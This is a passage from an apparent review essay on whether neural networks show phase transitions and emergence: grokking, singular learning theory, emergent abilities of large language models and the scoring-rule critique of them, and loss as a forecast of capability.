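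The learning rates also show no clear phase boundary. With 2,000 warm-up steps, training succeeded at 0.0009 and 0.0012 but failed at 0.0010. Gokden had to search for combinations that worked, and reports that this was harder at low learning rates, so the models did not tune themselves. All ten models are the same size, so they cannot be used to test finite-size scaling. Gokden states that the correlation length diverges, but the main results include no correlation lengths, avalanche sizes or critical exponents.

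The sub-critical models reached a lower training loss than the near-critical ones, but one of them produced strings of unrelated words, while a near-critical model produced mostly grammatical sentences. Gokden attributes the incoherent text to overfitting and a lack of long-range correlations.

The model's equations suggest a simpler possibility. The network computes its internal arrays from a sum over all positions in the text, and only later applies the mask that hides future words. The whole text is present during training, so the arrays could contain information about the words that the network is supposed to predict. A network that used this information would have a low loss in training but fail when writing, because the future words would not exist yet. If the arrays were the same for every text, they could contain no information about those words and the network would have to learn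 to predict normally, which would explain why an order parameter near zero goes with better writing. One test would be to change the later words of a text and see whether the model's predictions at earlier positions change.

### Heavy-tailed updates and weights

Other researchers have looked for power laws in training itself, including avalanches in the gradients of networks that grok. In *Heavy-tailed update distributions arise from information-driven self-organization in nonequilibrium learning* (2025), Zhang and Tang (the same Tang who worked with Bak) found stable power laws in the sizes of weight updates. They conclude that training naturally operates near a critical state, which they attribute to a balance between randomness and the demands of the task.

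A heavy tail, in which very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can also arise in a single weight. Suppose each training step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by a random factor and then adds a little noise. The factor is random because each batch of examples gives the loss a different curvature. If the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the frequency of large distances falls as their size to the power $-2$. If it is 0.3 or 1.5 with equal probability, the power is about $-2.5$. Power laws occur over a range of factors, so the factors don't have to be at a critical value.

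*Dataset-Learning Duality and Emergent Criticality* identifies another source of power-law fluctuations in a network's weights, the combination of activation function and loss function. In its simplified model, several such combinations produce these fluctuations even when the data are not critical. The paper calls this criticality in the learning dynamics, but a power law that comes from the choice of functions is not evidence that the network has tuned itself to a critical state.

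In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and drew links between units whose activities were strongly correlated. After about 100 training steps, the links briefly joined much of the network, as coloured squares do in percolation, and then thinned out. At the end of training, the number of links per unit still followed a power law over a limited range, with an exponent of about 1.34. The sizes of fully linked groups had an exponent of 3.02, compared with 1.97 at the transition. Liu and Wang call the final state "quasi-critical".

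This approach measures correlations and how they change with size, so it is closer to the physics of phase transitions than a histogram of updates is. But the transition became less distinct in larger networks, so it does not pass the usual test for a critical point. The larger networks ended training with many units still linked, and Liu and Wang suggest that they use more of their units for the task.

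Heavy-tailed weights are taken as a sign that a network is near a transition, but they can also change that transition. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that networks that feed their activity back into themselves become chaotic more gradually when their weights are heavy-tailed. They therefore stay near the edge of chaos over a wider range of weight strengths, but their activity is less varied. Finding heavy-tailed weights in a trained network therefore does not show that training has brought it to a particular critical value.

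## Grokking, or sudden generalisation during training

Some networks fit their training examples early, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then start to generalise. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking* and gave it that name. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In addition modulo 97, 60 + 50 = 13. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, which had to learn from examples how the symbols were related.

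In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but hardly generalised before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to do as well on the rest of the table. This later rise in accuracy took up most of the run, so its delay is more striking than its speed.

Less data made the delay longer. On another task, when the network trained on only 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training.

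Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights fits its training examples quickly but generalises only after its weights have shrunk. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, so an explanation that applies only to neural networks can't cover every case.

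### A circuit that forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one network performs addition after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The trained network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

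$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would score 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6.

When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose significantly. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%. They turned these two tests into progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are missing. Together the measures divide training into three phases:

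| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls; the five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

The network therefore builds its method of addition during 8,000 epochs in which its test performance barely changes, because what it has memorised still distorts its answers to unseen sums. Weight decay favours the addition circuit, which solves the task with smaller weights, and eventually removes what was memorised. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

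Test loss is a graded measure and also drops suddenly, so the jump is not just a product of yes-or-no scoring. The weights shrink sharply during cleanup, which is a change in the network itself. But the new ability had begun to form before then.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related account, in which a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one compete under weight decay. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too few examples.

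Progress measures of this kind are limited because researchers usually derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of criticality that would predict when the jump will come.

### Free energy and the number of examples

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers such a notion for an idealised learner. This learner gives every setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well the setting explains the data, rather than following a path through the possible weights. A region of settings can become probable either because its best setting fits very well or because it contains a great many settings that fit nearly as well.

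Let $L$ be the lowest average loss in a region. Suppose that the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ when $\varepsilon$ becomes small. With $n$ examples, settings whose loss exceeds $L$ by much more than $1/n$ become improbable, so the volume that still matters is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's total probability is then proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Its free energy is minus the logarithm of this:

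$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n .$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, but it is lower in a neural network, where many changes to the weights don't affect the output.

Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The more accurate solution gains $0.01n$ from its better fit and loses $5\log n$ through its complexity. If smaller terms are ignored, the two balance near $n=4{,}170$:

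| Examples | Gain from accuracy | Cost of complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 35.0 | 40.8 | The simpler one, by about 330 to 1 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | The more accurate one, by about 1,700 to 1 |

This is a discontinuous transition, like boiling. Probability moves from one region to another without passing through the solutions in between.

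In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two. The weights of its solutions form polygons. The free-energy formula predicted that hexagons would replace pentagons as the more probable solution at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights according to their probabilities, the change occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

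### From examples to training steps

Grokking occurs over training time, as the weights change while the data set stays the same. This differs from a transition that occurs as the number of examples increases. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be connected, and they never saw the change from pentagon to hexagon during ordinary training.

Grokking also differs from the worked example in that the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly by the time the network groks, so $nL$ is nearly the same for both. The generalising solution should have the lower free energy because it is simpler, and a complexity gap of 5 would favour it at 500 examples as well as at 5,000. Free energy can therefore explain which solution is preferable, but not why the network takes so long to reach it.

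In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 53 and estimated $\lambda$ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 runs, $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums increased. This supports the view that the network moves to a simpler solution.

Their formulas do not establish the same ordering, however. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, they give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for generalising. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler therefore comes from the measurements.

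Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. Their grokking times followed the expected trend, but the fit was poor, and a second experiment was inconclusive. The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states rather than on the energy difference between them. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

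*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does estimate a barrier. It treats the memorising network like water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance makes it freeze. The disturbances come from training on a random batch of examples at each step. In simplified networks that the experimenters had deliberately trapped in a poor solution, the escape time $\tau$ followed

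$$\ln\tau \propto \frac{B}{\eta},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Larger batches produce less noise and so delay the escape exponentially. But Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes this source of noise, and their networks still grokked. Noise may help some networks to escape, but it can't be a general explanation. In Nanda's network, weight decay pushed the weights towards the new solution without any need for a random jump.

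### Gradients as avalanches

Ping Wang looked for a transition in training time itself, using methods from self-organised criticality. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, feeds a network's gradients into a cascade modelled on the Olami–Feder–Christensen earthquake model. The procedure works as follows:

1. Treat each weight as a site, and link the sites in a randomly generated graph in which a few sites have many links.
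2. Give each site the gradient of its weight, and set a threshold that only the largest tenth of the gradients exceed.
3. Let every site above the threshold pass 30% of its gradient to its neighbours in equal shares. Repeat until no site is above the threshold or a maximum number of rounds has passed.
4. Count all the times that a site passed on gradient. This is the size of the avalanche.

Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of weights $N$ and fits the largest avalanche to

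$$s_{\max}\propto N^D.$$

If $D=1$, doubling the number of weights doubles the largest avalanche. If $D=1.2$, it multiplies the largest avalanche by 2.3.

The first experiment used the XOR task, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. As the networks learned it, $D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20. A companion paper, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), studied transformers learning addition modulo 59, where $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang interprets $D=1$ as a critical state that attracts both kinds of network from opposite sides.

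In Wang's controls, random gradients gave a $D$ of about 1 on five kinds of graph, and networks that never generalised kept a $D$ above 1. The crossing also remained when Wang computed the cascades separately from training, although this changed $D$ by up to 0.14 for addition, which is more than the difference between 1 and either 1.12 or 0.92.

The XOR result is not evidence about grokking in the usual sense. The task has only four possible inputs, and the network trains on all of them, so there is no test set and no delayed generalisation. The scaling ranges are also short. The largest network has 25 times as many weights as the smallest for XOR, and 17 times as many for addition.

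The method itself largely produces a value of $D$ near 1. The threshold makes a tenth of all weights active at the start, so doubling the number of weights doubles the first round of the avalanche whatever the gradients are, whereas a sandpile avalanche starts from a single grain. The graph is also imposed from outside, and its links do not follow the network's own connections. The test with five graphs used random gradients, which have no correlations for a graph to spread, so it does not show that the graph is unimportant for real gradients.

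Wang also claims that $D$ can predict grokking 100 to 200 epochs in advance. At epoch 100, $D$ was about 1.02 for the networks that grokked and 1.75 for those that did not. But the two groups contained different mixtures of network sizes, and $D$ describes a whole group, so it could not be measured from a single training run. Networks generalised between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000, so some of those that grokked may already have done so by epoch 100. A fair test would be to predict the outcome of new runs from matched groups.

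Even if the crossing is real, it is not self-organised criticality, because $D$ passes through 1 and moves away, whereas a sandpile stays at its critical state once it gets there. Wang's first paper describes a brief reorganisation rather than sustained criticality. The changes in $D$ may still reveal something about correlations between gradients, but they do not show that training tunes a network to a critical point.

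### Synergy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, interpret grokking as emergence through synergy, or information that parts provide only together. Their measure does not require anyone to know the circuit first. For $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, the O-information is

$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j)-H(Z\setminus Z_j)\right],$$

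where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of all the variables and $Z\setminus Z_j$ means all of them except $Z_j$. It is positive when shared information, or redundancy, dominates and negative when synergy does. Three copies of one coin toss give $+1$ bit. Two independent tosses and a third variable that records whether they match give $-1$ bit, because any two of the variables determine the third but one alone reveals nothing about the others.

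Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden units on addition modulo 97. They grouped the units into ten clusters and searched for the combination of clusters with the most synergy. Synergy rose while test accuracy was still low, then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first combines features into a general solution and then removes unneeded connections. This resembles the circuit formation and cleanup that Nanda and colleagues found.

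An early peak in synergy also distinguished the settings that led to grokking from those that did not. But each setting had only five runs, and Clauw and colleagues say that using the peak to predict grokking needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests. To test whether synergy causes generalisation, they trained the most synergistic part of the network alone. It generalised, but in some cases the remaining units did almost as well, so synergy may accompany generalisation without causing it.

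The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) found a shift towards redundancy when a different kind of model grokked on pictures of clothing. It measured the model's outputs, whereas Clauw and colleagues measured hidden units, so both results can be right. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for using such measures more widely, but researchers can't treat increased synergy as a general sign of grokking until they agree on which parts of a network to compare.

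### Testing for a phase transition

The phase-transition accounts also differ on the kind of transition. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derives a discontinuous transition, while *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes solvable models by Žunkovič and Ilievski with exact critical exponents.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied finite-size scaling to grokking. They trained one transformer design on addition modulo $p$, treating $p$ as the system's size and the fraction of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is in a few directions. They averaged it over the end of each run and ran every setting from 50 different starting points.

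As $p$ increased from 53 to 251, the change between the two kinds of final state became sharper. At a critical point, one statistic should have the same value for every $p$. Its curves for different $p$ crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39, or 0.42 in a closer study with $p$ up to 397. The variation between runs also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing higher as $p$ increased. A power law described this growth better than a curve that levels off. The difference in AIC, a standard measure for comparing models, was 16.8, and 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

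This is much better evidence of a phase transition than one steep curve. Still, the largest $p$ is less than eight times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues compared the power law with only one simple levelling-off curve. They also could not determine the type of transition. At the two largest sizes, one statistic was negative, as expected for a discontinuous transition. But such a transition should also divide the runs near the boundary into two distinct groups, and the runs formed only one.

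The experiment varied the fraction of data between runs, so it does not establish that the jump within a single run is a phase transition. The limit of 40,000 training steps may also affect the boundary. Power and colleagues found that networks with less data take far longer to generalise, so some runs that had not generalised by the limit might have done so later. If each percentage point of data removed adds 45% to the time needed, as it did on their task, a limit ten times higher would lower the boundary by about six points. Repeating the experiment with longer runs would show whether the boundary moves.

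## Sudden gains in ability as language models grow

Grokking happens within a single training run, but language models can also seem to jump in ability from one model to the next, when a large model does something that smaller models of the same design could not. The standard example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

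*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models, so of the four meanings of emergence, this one combines abruptness with unpredictability.

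One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that a different kind of network might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without that change.

However, the number of weights is not quite the right control parameter. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher rose above chance at 280 billion weights and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Both used about $5\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in training, but Chinchilla used them to train fewer weights on more text.

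### How scoring can produce a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score goes from 11% to 35% to 90%, although the model has improved steadily on every token.

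Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of asking whether the whole answer was right, and the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-recognition networks appear to jump in ability by choosing a harsh enough score.

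The addition figures fit this argument well. If every sum is equally hard, the loss on a whole answer is minus the logarithm of the accuracy:

| Weights | Accuracy | Loss on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 4.6 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 2.5 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.22 |

From the first model to the second, the number of weights grows by a factor of 2.2 and the loss shrinks by a factor of 1.8. From the second to the third, the weights grow by a factor of 13.5 and the loss shrinks by a factor of 11.3, so nothing special seems to happen between 13 and 175 billion weights. A power law through the first two points predicts an accuracy of about 72% for the largest model, though rounding in the 1% figure alone could move this forecast to between 63% and 81%. Three points can't establish a law, but a researcher who had plotted loss instead of accuracy would not have been greatly surprised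 by the third model's result.

The scoring rule explains the shape of the curve but not how fast the model improves. In the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times as many weights reduce a model's overall loss by only about 16%. The same increase reduced the loss on addition by roughly a factor of eight. Addition therefore improved far faster than language modelling in general, and this difference still needs an explanation.

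### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring rules as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because it didn't let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers also can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

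Du and colleagues tested such cases in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tracked accuracy and two continuous scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test throughout training. The continuous scores were the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options. With four options, uniform guessing has a Brier score of $0.75^2 + 3\times0.25^2 = 0.75$, and certainty in the right option scores zero. All three measures stayed flat until the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold, and then improved.

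They therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition handles Gopher and Chinchilla better than one based on size. The threshold may still come from the test format. To beat chance, a model has to connect what it knows with the letters A to D, and it may learn to do that quite suddenly after acquiring the knowledge gradually.

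Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also dispute that smoother scores remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises another objection, that the choice of score also depends on what counts as mastering a task. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers has little use for an answer with most of its digits right, so a sudden rise in usable answers matters to them even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

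Some jumps may instead reflect chance differences between training runs. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes, using many random seeds for each size. On tasks such as handling longer sequences than in training, some runs succeeded and others of the same size failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs changed gradually as the models grew.

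Suppose that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and that the chance of success rises smoothly from 20% to 80% as models grow. The average score then rises smoothly from 26% to 74%. But a developer who can afford only one run at each size will probably see scores near 10% followed by scores near 90%. Large language models are so expensive to train that most published curves have one run per size, so readers can't tell whether a jump arose this way or from a threshold that every run would cross at the same size. In either case, the split between successful and failed runs is not a product of scoring, because networks of the same size end up with different abilities.

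### Skills learned one at a time

A model's overall loss falls smoothly as it grows, which seems hard to reconcile with sudden gains in particular abilities. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) reconciled them in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns skills in indivisible units, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the $k$-th most useful skill is needed for a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a network that has learned $n$ skills still lacks the rest, and its remaining loss is proportional to

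$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Each new skill lowers the loss in one step, but the steps are so many and so small that the total loss follows a smooth power law. With $\alpha=0.4$, learning ten times as many skills removes 60% of the remaining loss. The thousandth skill is needed about 630 times less often than the tenth, so learning it barely lowers the overall loss. But it could raise the score on a test that requires exactly that skill from chance to nearly perfect.

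Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. It learned each task abruptly, starting with the most common, while its average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism works, but Michaud and colleagues had built the separate units into the problem.

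"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" examined language models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens in real text dropped suddenly with scale, while on others it declined gradually. It then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the theory that these tokens draw on the same skill. Some groups were easy to interpret, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes matched the theory's predictions only roughly and depend on the grouping method, so it is still unclear whether most of a language model's knowledge is made up of separate skills.

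### Percolation of learned combinations

In Michaud's model, a sharp gain comes from learning one thing, but Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Kyogo Kawaguchi and colleagues proposed in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) that it can also come from learning many things that suddenly connect. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties can describe which objects. The networks saw only some of the permitted combinations and had to work out the others.

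A diagram can show the objects in one column and the properties in another, with a line for each combination the network has learned. If two objects share some properties, they probably share others, so the network can infer new combinations by following chains of lines. When there are few lines, every chain is short. Once there are enough, most of the lines join into one large cluster, and the network can infer combinations throughout it.

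The threshold follows from the same reasoning as for a branching process. If there are $N_1$ objects and $N_2$ properties, and each possible line is present with probability $q$, an object leads to about $qN_2$ properties and each of those leads back to about $qN_1$ objects. A chain keeps going when the product of these two numbers exceeds 1, so the critical value is

$$q_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_1N_2}},$$

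which amounts to $\sqrt{N_1N_2}$ lines in all. With 1,000 objects and 10,000 properties, about 3,200 combinations out of 10 million are enough.

The formula also implies that quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of combinations the network must learn before its ability jumps. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with different numbers of properties and found that more properties delayed the jump roughly as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a steep curve, for the same reason that finite-size scaling is. The theory predicts how the position of the jump depends on the structure of the data, and the experiment could have contradicted it. However, these jumps occurred during training, and nobody has mapped the objects, properties and connections that a large language model would need for addition or legal reasoning.

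### Five conditions for calling it emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who do not think that emergence requires a jump, would use the word for language models only when a model succeeds at a task by means of new, coarse-grained representations inside the network. They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same kind creates a new organisation with a shorter description | The pattern of a network's weights changes form at the size where its test loss peaks |
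| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, brings an organisation that needs a new description | Jumps on tests, but with no clear phases |
| Compression | The system itself uses a compressed representation to work better | A transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello forms an internal map of the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small set of elements from which it can build up its data | Abstract units in some transformers, and regular patterns in networks that process images |
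| Generalisation | Abilities gained on one task solve different ones | Models trained on text can continue the course of a physical system without further training |

They are cautious about nearly all of this evidence. They think the Othello network's map may be a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network uses the map to choose moves. They accept the first example, from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, as an emergent capability. It involves double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as a network grows. Double descent alone would not persuade them, because it can occur even when fitting a straight line, but in this case the network's internal structure also changed at the peak.

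Their doubts about criticality apply to every jump that Wei and colleagues listed. Temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of text. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure. Nothing selected the atoms for that property. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model takes its structure from a complex environment, which for a language model is the text it is trained on.

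Knowledge-in emergence is harder to establish because training adjusts every weight individually. Training may have put an ability there, as a programmer puts a function into a calculator. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program often does nothing useful until its last piece is in place, and nobody calls its sudden success emergent. The same could be said of a skill in Michaud's model. Percolation comes closer to the criteria of Krakauer and colleagues, since many learned combinations join into one structure, but they would still want to see that structure inside the network.

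Their standard is demanding but can be met. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed after it grokked had learned addition from examples, so it is a knowledge-in system. Yet its rotations compress the addition table, provide a new basis and generalise to sums outside the training set. Nobody has described most abilities of large language models in nearly as much detail, so there is too little evidence to say whether those abilities meet the standard.

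### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is highly capable, but it can't draw an analogy between two of its functions or adapt one of them to a new purpose. They define intelligence as using a few compact ideas to solve many kinds of problem quickly and with little effort. The inverse-square law is one such idea, which physicists extended from gravity to electricity and sound. A person can also reorganise their knowledge within minutes of hearing one sentence of explanation, whereas a monkey needs long training. Krakauer and colleagues had seen no demonstration of this in a language model, and wrote that there was "little reason to expect" such models to be intelligent.

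They published this in September 2025, using a gifted mathematician as their example of someone who is more than an assembly of calculators. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

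These proofs make it hard to compare language models to calculators. A calculator carries out a procedure that its designers already know, but nobody had a procedure for settling these questions. The proofs also make it less likely that models succeed mainly by recalling solved examples.

The proofs are less decisive evidence of intelligence as Krakauer and colleagues define it, which is doing more with less. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to a century of continuous work by one agent, which looks more like doing "more with more". But a long search can still end in a simple idea, and human mathematicians had also spent decades on these problems. Finding out whether the models reached their proofs through a few reusable concepts would require examining the proofs and the networks' internal workings. If intelligence by definition requires using few resources, a theorem alone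 cannot prove that its discoverer is intelligent, and part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

### Forecasting the next jump

Jacob Steinhardt considered what jumps mean for forecasting in a series of essays called *More Is Different for AI* (2022), which borrows Anderson's title. He defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour caused by a quantitative change in a system, and Wei and colleagues based their general definition on his. In one of his examples, a small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear chain reaction. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should supplement extrapolation from current systems with thought experiments and comparisons with other things, such as human beings. He also thought that experimental findings often carry over to much larger systems better than people expect.

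A physicist can predict when uranium will start a self-sustaining chain reaction by measuring its branching parameter, which rises smoothly to 1 as the amount of uranium grows. Forecasters of AI would like a similar quantity, one that changes smoothly and has known thresholds.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the loss on unseen text as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He included the losses of OpenAI's own models, measured on the company's private computer code before any later stage of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. The gap looks small beside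 the difference in what the models can do, though Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it striking how closely the loss follows people's impressions of the models.

Kaplan, now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage, called pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of overall ability:

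| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3. These results don't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models trained on the same data in the same way, but a loss threshold found under one training method may not hold under another.

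Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used reasoning models with public weights to estimate how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among models with equal loss, ability still rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. This suggests that loss does not reflect about half of the progress, although the share may differ at the companies with the strongest models.

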